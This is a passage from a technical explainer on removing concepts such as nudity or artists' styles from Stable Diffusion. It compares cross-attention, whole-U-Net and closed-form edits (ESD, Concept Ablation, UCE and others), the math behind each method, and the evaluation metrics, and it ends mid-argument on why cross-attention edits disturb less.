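# Removing concepts from diffusion models by editing cross-attention or the whole network

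## How a text-to-image diffusion model uses a prompt, and which weights an edit can change

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the web, and the models also learn unintended things, including the styles of living artists and how to draw nudity. Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it stops generating one chosen concept, called the target concept. Developers could instead retrain the model on cleaned data, but that takes a lot of computation. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0. That model's developers had filtered explicit images out of the training set, but it still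 drew exposed bodies in the paper's tests.

Anyone who edits a model to remove a concept has to decide which weights to change. The prompt enters the image network through its cross-attention layers, and an edit can change only those layers, only the other layers, or the whole network. Changing only the cross-attention layers is meant to do less damage to images of other things. Researchers disagree about how well it does that, and about how reliably such a small edit keeps the concept removed.

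### Removing noise step by step

To train the network, developers take an image, mix in a random amount of Gaussian noise, and have the network predict the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ is the noisy image at noise level $t$, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. A text encoder turns the prompt into the text embedding $c$, a set of vectors with one for each token (a word or piece of a word).

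To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image and the sampler subtracts part of that prediction. This repeats, typically some tens of times, until an image is left. Every step uses the same weights, so an edit to them affects the image repeatedly, and a small change early on can lead the later steps to a different result.

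The prompt usually gets extra weight through classifier-free guidance, the method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the caption now and then gives way to a null token, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At generation time the sampler computes both predictions and combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big]$$

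Ho and Salimans write this as $(1+w)$ times the prompted prediction minus $w$ times the unprompted one, which is the same formula with $\alpha = 1 + w$. At $\alpha = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the sampler also moves away from what the model would generate without a prompt (*Generative Models*, 2026). Stronger guidance improves individual images but reduces the variety among them.

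Gandikota and colleagues used $\alpha = 7.5$ for their test images. At that setting, the guided prediction is 7.5 times the prompted prediction minus 6.5 times the unprompted one, so if an edit changes only the prompted prediction, the guided prediction changes by 7.5 times as much. For the unprompted prediction, Stable Diffusion uses the embedding of an empty string, which passes through the same cross-attention layers as any other prompt, so an edit to those layers can change both predictions.

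### The three parts of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues proposed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). It removes noise from a compressed version of the image, called the latent, rather than from the pixels. Its three parts are in separate folders in *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, CompVis' official repository for version 1.4.

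The text encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, produces the text embedding. OpenAI had already trained it to match images with captions, and it was kept fixed while the U-Net was trained, according to the model card for CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 1*. The U-Net predicts the noise and has 860 million weights, according to a copy of the project's documentation on GitLink. The image decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. Each side of the latent is one-eighth the length of the image's side, so a 512-by-512 image comes from a 64-by-64 latent.

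Erasure methods differ in which of these parts they change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes some that retrain the text encoder. One advantage is that the cleaned encoder also works in other models built on CLIP. The dispute over cross-attention, though, is about weights inside the U-Net.

A U-Net shrinks its image features in stages and then enlarges them again. Much of its computation is convolution, which combines each position with its neighbours, and a separate set of weights feeds in the current noise level. At several resolutions, the U-Net also has transformer blocks, each with three kinds of layer. Self-attention layers bring each image position information from the other positions, feed-forward layers process each position by itself, and cross-attention layers bring in information from the prompt. Stable Diffusion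 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023, *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*).

### What happens in a cross-attention layer

Each cross-attention layer computes three sets of vectors, called queries, keys and values:

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,c, \qquad V = W_V\,c$$

The image features $\varphi(z_t)$ supply the queries, one per position. The text embedding $c$ supplies the keys and the values, one of each per token. The layer then combines them:

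$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. Take the prompt "a vase of roses" and one position in the half-formed image. The layer multiplies that position's query with the key of every token and divides by $\sqrt{d}$. The softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output for that position is the average of the value vectors under those weights. If petals are forming there, one would expect "roses" to get most of the weight. Loosely, the keys settle where in the picture a word has influence and the values settle what the influence is.

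The keys and values depend only on the prompt, so they are the same at every denoising step and for every random start. Only the queries change as the picture develops. Orgad and colleagues built their editing method on this property. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* that the key and value matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, are also the only weights in the U-Net that take the text embedding as direct input. For the same reason, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) attributes the visual meaning of text tokens to cross-attention.

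The text encoder mixes information between tokens before passing it to the U-Net, so a concept can also be present in the vectors of tokens that don't name it. In "a pack of blue roses", for example, the vector for "roses" already carries some information about blue. Orgad and colleagues rely on this to make a model draw blue roses by default. They take the "roses" vector from the longer prompt and discard the "blue" vector.

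The cross-attention layers are a small part of the network. Kumari and colleagues put them at 5% of the diffusion model's parameters, or roughly 43 million of its 860 million weights. Orgad and colleagues put the key and value matrices alone at 2.2%, or roughly 19 million. Most of the remaining cross-attention weights are in the query matrices and the matrices that project each layer's output back into the image features.

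Cross-attention layers may matter more than their size suggests. Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned the whole U-Net on pictures of moongates (circular garden gates) and measured how much each layer's weights changed relative to their original values. The cross-attention weights changed most. But this experiment added a concept, and removing one may not affect the same layers.

### Three scopes of edit

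- A cross-attention edit changes only weights in the cross-attention layers. It may train all of them. Closed-form edits, which solve a least-squares problem for the new matrices and need no gradient training, usually change just $W_K$ and $W_V$.
- A non-cross-attention edit changes U-Net weights outside the cross-attention layers and leaves cross-attention fixed.
- A whole-U-Net edit may change every weight of the U-Net.

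The method names in the literature do not match these scopes well. The worst match is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), by Gandikota and colleagues, which is also the method researchers compare against most often. ESD fine-tunes the U-Net so that its noise prediction for the target concept points away from that concept. Of its two main variants, ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers and ESD-u trains all the other layers, which the paper calls "unconditional."

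ESD-u changes most of the U-Net but not all of it, although the "u" can be misread as "U-Net". In a copy of the ESD training script on Hugging Face, the ESD-u option skips every cross-attention weight, the noise-level embedding and the final output layers. A separate option, "full", trains all the weights. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights, about 5% of the U-Net, so the two methods train entirely separate sets of weights. Comparing them therefore gives no direct evidence about an edit that changes both sets together.

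Later papers add to the confusion about which weights ESD changes. Kim and Qi group ESD with methods that fine-tune the diffusion backbone, which they separate from methods that target cross-attention. They then describe its second variant, ESD-u, as training "non-attention modules", although it does train self-attention. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, introduces ESD as a method that modifies cross-attention. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) says that ESD updates the parameters of the U-Net, then says in the next line that the paper's own experiments use ESD-x. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) also first says that ESD updates "the U-Net parameters", but then distinguishes the variants correctly.

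So a row marked "ESD" in a results table could be either edit, and a reader has to look in the appendix to find out which. Even the full variant name doesn't specify the training settings. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD-x, but with 200 training iterations per removal at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, where the original used 1,000 iterations at $10^{-5}$.

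### What the measures count, and what they miss

An erasure experiment has to show that the edit removed the target concept and left everything else intact. No single metric measures both, and each of the usual metrics misses something that matters when comparing edits to cross-attention with edits to the whole network.

Classifier accuracy is the most direct measure of whether an edit removed a concept. Experimenters generate many images per class, run an image classifier on them, and count how often its top answer matches the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues used 500 images for each of ten object classes and a standard ResNet-50 classifier. The edit should sharply reduce accuracy on the removed class without changing it on the others. However, the classifier recognises only a fixed list of classes, which seldom includes artists' styles. Accuracy also doesn't measure image quality, so a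 poor image of a dog counts as fully correct if the classifier still recognises the breed. The edited model's accuracy has to be compared with the unedited model's, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a recognisable cassette player only 15.6% of the time even before editing.

The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt. CLIP maps both to vectors and the score is their similarity, averaged over many prompts, usually captions from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) ignores individual prompts and compares two whole sets of images, generated and real. An image-recognition network turns every image into a feature vector, and the distance uses the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each set:

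$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower is better. Both numbers measure the model's overall performance over a broad range of prompts, and they can stay the same even when something specific breaks.

The clearest evidence that CLIP score and FID can miss an edit's side effects comes from Orgad and colleagues. Their edits changed defaults, such as making dogs green, rather than removing concepts. After the edits, the share of correct images for related concepts that should not have changed, such as cats and foxes, fell from 90% to 68%. The CLIP score fell only from 31.24 to 30.88, and FID improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10.

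The nudity edits of Gandikota and colleagues show a similar pattern. At two edit strengths, the CLIP score stayed within 0.001 of the original model's 0.1592, while classification accuracy on ordinary objects fell by 7% and 14%. A nearly unchanged CLIP score or FID is therefore weak evidence of locality, meaning that the edit changes outputs only for the target concept.

FID also varies between papers for the same method and settings, so a difference of a point or two between papers means very little. When Gandikota and colleagues remeasured two settings of a rival method, they got 18.71 instead of the published 16.90, and 25.29 instead of 18.76.

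LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures the distance between two images in the features of a trained vision network. The original and edited models each generate one of the images from the same prompt and starting noise. The distance should be high for the target concept and low for everything else. LPIPS detects small disturbances that the averages hide, but it can't distinguish damage from harmless change, so it also rises if the edited model generates a different but equally good cat.

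The usual test for nudity runs a detector, NudeNet, over images generated from Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts. Many of them are implicit prompts, which lead to the target concept without naming it, and this makes the test harder than typing "nudity" into the model. Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Most of the prompts never produced nudity even in version 1.4, so the comparison depends on the roughly one in six that did. The same researchers found that the detector raised too many false alarms for one category of body part, and they checked those images by hand. A damaged model can also score well on this test, because an image with no recognisable person in it passes.

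Researchers separately test whether someone can get the concept back. They report an attack success rate, the share of deliberately chosen inputs for which the edited model still produces the target concept. Kim and Qi sort these attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model's internals. The rate means little without knowing that level of access and which detector decided that an attack had worked. A high rate proves that the model can still produce the concept, but a low rate doesn't rule this out, because someone may later find a better attack.

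Many comparisons of which weights to edit use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, and some of the test material was chosen to suit what that model can draw. Orgad and colleagues, for example, wrote 147 test entries and kept the 104 that version 1.4 could draw well enough to judge. Several newer models process text and image together in joint attention layers, which have no separate set of cross-attention weights to edit.

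## How a removal edit is computed

Every removal method needs a rule for what the edited model should predict when the target concept appears in the prompt. One option is to reverse training by changing the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the noise in images of the concept. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari et al., 2023) tested a version of this with a cap on the loss and a penalty on large weight changes. Removing the film robot R2D2 this way changed pictures of BB8, a robot the edit was meant to preserve, more than the paper's proposed method did. One likely reason is that a prediction can be wrong in many ways, and this rule doesn't specify which one the model should produce.

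Most methods give the edited model a specific target to predict. Some compute this target and train the weights by gradient descent until the model's prediction matches it. Others solve directly for new key and value matrices, without training. With gradient descent, the loss can be chosen separately from the weights to train, so a single method can have both a cross-attention version and a whole-U-Net version.

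### ESD: training away from the concept

Gandikota and colleagues begin with the distribution of images that they would like the edited model to have:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ denotes the original weights, $\theta$ denotes the edited weights, and $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows the concept $c$. The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the removal. Suppose one image has a 0.9 probability of showing the concept and another has 0.1. The edit divides the first image's likelihood relative to the second by 9 at $\eta = 1$ and by 729 at $\eta = 3$.

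Nobody can compute this distribution directly. But a diffusion model only needs the gradient of its logarithm, because the noise prediction is that gradient up to a scaling factor. Bayes' rule rewrites the awkward term:

$$\log P(c \mid x) = \log P(x \mid c) + \log P(c) - \log P(x)$$

The middle term doesn't depend on the image, so it vanishes when we take the gradient with respect to $x$. That leaves

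$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,\big[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big]$$

At a given noise level, a result called Tweedie's formula converts each of these gradients into a noise prediction, with the same factor for every term. The factor cancels, and the edited model gets this target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\big]$$

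This is the classifier-free guidance formula with $-\eta$ in place of $\alpha$. At $\eta = 1$, the target is as far from the unprompted prediction as the concept's prediction is, but in the opposite direction.

The derivation starts with a formula that describes every image the model might generate, under any prompt, but ends with one that sets the prediction only for the prompt $c$. Training therefore corrects the model only when the prompt is "Van Gogh", even though the first formula describes a model that rarely draws anything like a Van Gogh under any prompt. The loss also has no term that keeps the predictions for other prompts unchanged, so the effect on them depends on which weights the training changes, and by how much.

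Each round of training has four steps:

1. Start from random noise and let the edited model partly generate an image for the prompt $c$, stopping at a randomly chosen noise level.
2. Run the frozen original model twice on this half-finished image, once with the prompt and once without it.
3. Combine the two predictions into the target above.
4. Run the edited model on the same image with the prompt, measure the squared error against the target, and update the chosen weights.

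Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, one image at a time. They need no training images, only the name of the concept.

Some details appear only in the code. By default, a copy of the training script on Hugging Face, *train-esd-class.py*, divides generation into 50 steps and uses a guidance strength of 3 for the practice images. Generation stops at a random step, so each round takes about 25 denoising steps on average to produce a practice image, and most of the computation goes into making these images rather than training on them. According to a comment in the script, practice images made with the concept's prompt seem to work better than those made with an empty prompt.

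The examples also change during training, because the edited model generates them. Early on, the half-finished images for "Van Gogh" look like his paintings. If the removal is working, later ones should show less of his style, so training then corrects the model on images that have little of it left.

The user never specifies what the model should draw instead of the concept. Suppose the edited model matched its target perfectly and its unprompted prediction didn't change. With the usual guidance strength of 7.5 and $\eta = 1$, the sampler would push the image away from the concept by 7.5 times the difference between the original model's prompted and unprompted predictions. The result is whatever lies in that direction, which may not be a sensible picture.

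### Concept Ablation: training towards an anchor

Concept Ablation, the method of Kumari and colleagues, has the user choose the replacement. This is the anchor concept, usually a broader category that includes the target, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity. The edited model's images for target prompts should then follow the same distribution as the original model's images for anchor prompts. Kumari and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

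$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\theta^*}(z_{0 \ldots T} \mid a)\;\|\;P_\theta(z_{0 \ldots T} \mid c)\big)$$

where $a$ is the anchor prompt and $z_{0 \ldots T}$ is the whole sequence of latents from pure noise to finished image. The sampler works one step at a time, so the divergence splits into a sum over steps. Each step draws from a Gaussian whose mean depends on the predicted noise. For two Gaussians with the same variance, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means, so the whole thing comes down to matching noise predictions:

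$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, a, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

with a weight $w_t$ for each noise level. In words, take a noisy picture of a cat, and train the model to make the same prediction for "a cute little Grumpy Cat" as for "a cute little cat".

Following this formula exactly would mean sampling from the original model throughout training and keeping two large networks in memory. To avoid this, Kumari and colleagues generate the anchor images once, before training, and add noise to them as needed. They also take the anchor prediction from the network they are editing, rather than from a frozen copy, and block the gradient through that prediction. Using the edited network this way assumes that the edit barely changes its output for the anchor.

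That assumption is risky when the target's name contains the anchor's name, as "Grumpy Cat" contains "cat", because changing one can easily change the other. To keep the anchor from changing, they add the ordinary diffusion loss on anchor images with their anchor prompts. This protects cats in general but gives no direct protection to dogs or anything else outside the anchor images.

There is also a simpler version of the loss, which Kumari and colleagues call noise-based. It pairs the generated cat images with the Grumpy Cat prompts and runs ordinary training on the false captions:

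$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

The second version trains the edited model to match the random noise in each image, while the first trains it to match another prediction. Kumari and colleagues found that the first version was faster and did less damage to related concepts, and they used it as their main method.

Most of the data come from the model itself. For a specific object or character, ChatGPT writes 200 prompts that contain the anchor, and the original model generates 1,000 images from them. Replacing "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" turns each anchor prompt into a target prompt. For a style, a search tool finds captions close to the word "painting", and the researchers add "in the style of" and the artist's name to each caption.

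Removing a memorised training image takes extra steps, because a paraphrase of the original caption often still reproduces the image. Kumari and colleagues used ChatGPT to write more paraphrases and measured how often each one reproduced the image. They used the three that did so most often, along with the original caption, as target prompts, and the ten that did so least often as anchors. They also removed any copies of the memorised image from the generated set before training.

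Concept Ablation and ESD are more similar than their derivations suggest. If Concept Ablation uses an empty prompt as its anchor, its ideal target is the unprompted prediction, which is also ESD's target at $\eta = 0$. When $\eta > 0$, ESD moves past the unprompted prediction, away from the concept, while Concept Ablation moves to a chosen replacement.

### Forget-Me-Not: shrinking the attention maps

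Both of those losses compare noise predictions, which are the output of the whole network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, instead measure something inside it. This is the attention map, the table of softmax weights in a cross-attention layer. Forget-Me-Not makes the target's part of the table small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\,\sum_{n \in N} \big\|A_\ell[\cdot, n]\big\|_2^2$$

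where $\ell$ runs over the cross-attention layers, $N$ is the set of positions that the target's tokens occupy in the prompt, and $A_\ell[\cdot, n]$ is the column for token $n$ in the attention map of layer $\ell$.

Training starts from reference images of the concept to be removed, which is Elon Musk in the paper's example. Each round takes one image, adds noise, runs the U-Net once with a prompt that names him, adds up the squared attention weights for his name, and updates the network to reduce the sum. The loss does not use a target image or noise prediction. If a concept has no good name or an ambiguous one, the user can first run textual inversion, which searches for a token embedding that reproduces the reference images. Zhang and colleagues found that textual inversion also made removal more precise for concepts that have names.

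Since the attention weights at each position add up to 1, other tokens in the prompt gain what the target's tokens lose. The loss doesn't specify which ones, so here too nobody chooses the replacement. The loss also doesn't constrain what the target's tokens would contribute if the image did attend to them. Since the text encoder mixes information between tokens, some of the concept may still reach the image through the other tokens, whose attention weights this loss doesn't penalize.

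Zhang and colleagues compared their method with what they call naive fine-tuning, which trains the model to associate the target's name with images of something else. This is almost the same as the noise-based version of Concept Ablation, but without the extra loss that protects the anchor. When they trained the name "Johnny Depp" on pictures generated from the prompt "a photo of man", visual details from those pictures appeared in images of other concepts.

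### Which weights the training changes

None of these losses determines which weights are edited. In the ESD script, a command-line option determines which of the U-Net's weights are selected by name and passed to the optimiser before training begins. The code that computes the loss is the same in every case.

For ESD-x, the script's cross-attention option selects every weight whose name contains "attn2", the label for cross-attention in Stable Diffusion's code. ESD-x therefore trains the query, key, value and output projection matrices in each cross-attention layer. Concept Ablation also has a version called "Cross-Attention", but Kumari and colleagues define it as training only the key and value matrices. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD-x trains more than twice as many weights as that version.

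The key and value matrices take the text embedding as input, so editing them changes how the layer processes particular words. The query and output matrices don't receive the embedding directly. Editing them changes how the layer processes image features or the averaged values, whatever the prompt. Two papers that both report a cross-attention edit may therefore have changed rather different parts of the layer's computation.

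Concept Ablation has two other versions, one that trains all the weights of the U-Net and one that trains only the text embedding in the text encoder. Kumari and colleagues tested all three versions with the same loss, so their comparison is one of the few direct tests of which weights to train.

Forget-Me-Not computes its loss entirely from attention maps, but Zhang and colleagues describe fine-tuning the U-Net, and the loss can train weights well outside the cross-attention layers. The attention map in a late layer depends on the image features that reach that layer, which depend on every convolution and self-attention layer before it. If all these weights are free to change, gradient descent can shrink the map by changing any of them. The only weights this loss can't train are those that affect no map, such as the value matrix of the last cross-attention layer and any weights after it.

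*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* is another paper that misdescribes ESD. Its section on erasing objects says that ESD-u freezes everything except cross-attention, when ESD-u actually freezes cross-attention and trains the other layers. A later section describes this correctly. The paper's accuracy figures for ESD-u match those that Gandikota and colleagues published for their own ESD-u models, so the comparison is with the edit outside cross-attention.

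### Spreading the edit over the whole network

Training every weight gives the optimiser the most freedom to remove the concept, but also the most ways to damage something else. Two methods from the wider field of machine unlearning try to limit that damage without choosing a layer type in advance.

Heng and Soh's *Selective Amnesia* (2023) makes some weights harder to change than others. It combines three terms. The first trains the target prompt on images from a substitute chosen by the user, much like the noise-based loss in Concept Ablation. The second is a penalty on moving each weight $\theta_i$ from its original value:

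$$\lambda \sum_i \frac{F_i}{2}\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

$F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's existing behaviour depends on that weight. Changing an important weight therefore increases the loss more than an equal change to an unimportant one. The third term trains the model on its own images of concepts it should keep, so that it can still generate them. The last two terms come from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new tasks without losing old ones.

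Kumari and colleagues considered unlearning methods that need Fisher information infeasible for models with billions of weights. The penalty above greatly reduces the storage needed by keeping one number per weight, whereas the full Fisher matrix would need one for every pair of weights. However, the penalty treats weights as if they mattered independently, so it can miss damage caused by several lightly penalized changes acting together.

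*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes a yes-or-no decision for each weight. It first computes the gradient of a loss on the target concept's data, using the original model. Weights with a large gradient are those where a small change would affect the target most, and only they may change:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} / \partial \theta_i| \ge \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

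The threshold $\gamma$ is usually set to the median, so half of the weights can be trained. The training resembles Concept Ablation. It matches the model's prediction for the target prompt to its prediction for a different concept, and it adds ordinary training on the data to be retained.

A large gradient shows that a weight matters for the target, but not that it matters only for the target. A convolution that helps to draw every face will have a large gradient for one celebrity, so SalUn may allow it to change. The data to keep must then protect the other faces. A cross-attention edit is instead based on the assumption that the type of layer is a better guide to what is safe to change than a measurement on the concept itself. Novello and Tonello (2026) point out in *Empty SPACE* that earlier methods that pick weights by saliency or prune them rely on backpropagation and don't specifically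 target cross-attention.

### Solving for the key and value matrices

Gradient methods adjust the weights repeatedly, checking the output each time. For the key and value matrices, we can compute the new weights directly. Their only input is the text embedding, so if we know which text vector should behave like which other, we know exactly what the new matrices should output.

Orgad and colleagues introduced this approach to text-to-image models with TIME. In their blue-roses edit, the new matrices should give each token of "a pack of roses" the output that the old matrices gave the same token in "a pack of blue roses". *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* applies the same idea to a concept and its replacement, to remove the concept rather than change a default. For example, its method, UCE, maps the artist "Kelly McKernan" to "art" and "nudity" to the empty prompt. When a name has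 several tokens, UCE aligns its last token with the last token of the replacement.

Let $W$ be one of the key or value matrices after the edit and $W^{o}$ the same matrix before it. Let $c_i$ be the text vectors to change, $a_i$ the vectors they should behave like, and $p_j$ the vectors of concepts to preserve. Novello and Tonello write the full objective with three terms:

$$\min_W \;\sum_i \|W c_i - W^{o} a_i\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_j \|W p_j - W^{o} p_j\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\,\|W - W^{o}\|_F^2$$

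The first term removes the targets. The second keeps the outputs for the preserved concepts as they were. The third sums the squared changes to the matrix entries, so it favours a small edit overall. TIME uses the first and third terms and has no list of concepts to preserve.

The objective is quadratic in $W$, so it has a minimum that we can find by setting the derivative to zero:

$$W\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^\top + \lambda_1 \sum_j p_j p_j^\top + \lambda_2 I\Big) = W^{o}\Big(\sum_i a_i c_i^\top + \lambda_1 \sum_j p_j p_j^\top + \lambda_2 I\Big)$$

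Call the bracket on the left $M$. Multiplying both sides by its inverse gives the new matrix:

$$W = W^{o}\Big(\sum_i a_i c_i^\top + \lambda_1 \sum_j p_j p_j^\top + \lambda_2 I\Big) M^{-1}$$

The bracket on the right differs from $M$ only in having $a_i c_i^\top$ where $M$ has $c_i c_i^\top$. So we can also write the result as the old matrix plus a correction:

$$W = W^{o} + W^{o} \sum_i (a_i - c_i)\,c_i^\top M^{-1}$$

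This has the same form as MEMIT, an earlier method for editing facts in language models. The correction adds the difference between replacement and target, in proportion to how strongly the input resembles the target as measured through $M$. With one target vector and no list to preserve, the target itself comes out as

$$W c = W^{o}\big[\,c + s\,(a - c)\,\big], \qquad s = \frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + \lambda_2}$$

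When $\lambda_2$ is small, $s$ is close to 1 and the matrix maps the target to almost the same output it used to produce for the replacement. A large $\lambda_2$ moves the target's output only part of the way toward the replacement's.

In the formula, the factor to the right of $W^{o}$ depends only on text vectors and the two $\lambda$ settings. If the editor uses the same lists and settings throughout, this factor is the same for the keys and values in every cross-attention layer. The edited model then behaves exactly like the original U-Net with one fixed linear transformation applied to every text vector before it enters, so the edit only redirects words inside the text embedding. A gradient-trained edit to the same matrices does not have this restriction because it can change each layer differently.

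### Setting the strength of a closed-form edit

The third term is also needed because $M$ must have an inverse. Each text vector in the lists adds at most one to the rank of $M$, and in Stable Diffusion 1.4 the vectors have 768 entries, so fewer than 768 vectors can't make $M$ invertible on their own. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* leaves this term out of its main formula but restores it in the appendix by adding one artificial concept to preserve along each coordinate axis, which together make up the identity matrix. If these are the only concepts on the list to preserve, UCE reduces to TIME.

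The suitable strength for that term varies greatly between edits. Orgad and colleagues used $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ for most edits and found that values below 0.01 made the calculation numerically unstable. When they adjusted the gender balance of pictures of professions, they searched for a separate value for each profession and arrived at 0.01 for "housekeeper" and 1,000,000 for "clerk". In a small validation test, editing only the value matrices generalized less well to related prompts than editing both keys and values, but it affected unrelated prompts less.

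A single penalty on the whole matrix treats an important neighbour the same as a vector that no prompt ever produces. The harm to neighbours becomes clear when there are many edits. Orgad and colleagues made 82 edits at once and got the new behaviour on 89% of the edited prompts, but only 47% of the images for neighbouring prompts stayed correct. UCE addresses this problem with a list of concepts to preserve, which lets the editor protect particular neighbours while the penalty covers everything else. The list may have to be long. In a test that removed ten artists, the UCE researchers concluded that they had to preserve at least 500 others to keep the model's performance on artists who were neither removed nor on the list.

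Later methods keep the basic calculation and change one part of it. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes LocoEdit, which changes only the layers and attention heads most responsible for the target concept. It also describes MACE, a hybrid method that first trains a LoRA adapter (a small add-on) for each concept and then merges the adapters with a closed-form step, which lets it remove up to 100 concepts together.

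Novello and Tonello keep all three terms of the UCE objective and add a fourth, a penalty that favours setting entries to zero. They argue that the usual penalty alone spreads tiny changes across the whole matrix, while the extra one concentrates the edit in fewer, larger changes. This objective has no one-step solution, so their method repeats a simple update 1,000 times.

*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces CASE, which computes the edit from the outputs of cross-attention layers during denoising instead of from the text vectors. These outputs reflect how the prompt affects the image, which the text vectors alone can't show. But collecting them requires running the model, which gives up some of the simplicity that made closed-form edits attractive.

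### Time and data

The table shows the computing resources each method uses, as reported in its paper. The experiments ran on different hardware, so small differences in time mean little.

| Method | Weights it changes | What the user supplies | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Query, key, value and output matrices in cross-attention | Name of the concept | 1,000 training steps |
| Concept Ablation, "Cross-Attention" version | Key and value matrices | Target and anchor, 200 prompts, 1,000 generated images | About 5 minutes |
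| Forget-Me-Not | U-Net | Reference images of the target | 35 training steps, about 30 seconds |
| TIME | Key and value matrices | A pair of prompts | About 0.4 seconds |
| UCE | Key and value matrices | Targets, replacements and, optionally, concepts to preserve | Under 1 minute |

Closed-form edits take less time and memory as a group, though the gap isn't always large. Forget-Me-Not takes 30 seconds, which is within the time limit given for UCE. Memory use can be compared more directly, because Novello and Tonello ran both kinds of method on the same model, Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to version 1.4. GPU memory use peaked at 8 GB for UCE and 19 GB for Concept Ablation. The changed weights took up 630 MB in both cases, as expected if both methods change the same matrices.

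Closed-form edits are fast mainly because they measure the error directly at the matrix, using a handful of text vectors. The exact formula matters less, since Novello and Tonello note that plain gradient descent on the least-squares objective would still be faster than training on the model's output. ESD and Concept Ablation measure the error at the end of the U-Net, so every update needs a forward and backward pass through the whole network, but it takes into account what the model predicts for an actual noisy image. A closed-form edit uses no images and relies on the keys and values being enough to control what the model draws.

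The same shortcut also limits closed-form edits to cross-attention. The UCE formula works for any linear layer in principle, but it needs a list of inputs and the output each should produce. The text encoder provides that list for the keys and values. The inputs to a convolution or self-attention layer are image features, which change with every picture and denoising step, and there is no ready-made list of what they should become.

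Some common comparisons are hard to interpret because the methods differ in more than which weights they change. If UCE disturbs other images less than ESD-u does, the reason could be that UCE changes different weights, that it moves the target to a mild replacement while ESD pushes past the unprompted prediction, or that it includes a penalty on change while ESD has none. To isolate the effect of the choice of weights, researchers have to keep the loss fixed and apply the same edit to different sets of weights.

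## Why a cross-attention edit should disturb less, and where the argument stops

The argument for editing cross-attention begins with what each weight matrix takes as input. For a key or value matrix, that is only the text. If an edit adds a change $\Delta W$ to such a matrix, its output for a text vector $e$ becomes

$$(W + \Delta W)\,e = We + \Delta W e$$

The edit shifts a token's key or value by $\Delta W e$, so it doesn't change if $\Delta W$ maps $e$ to zero.

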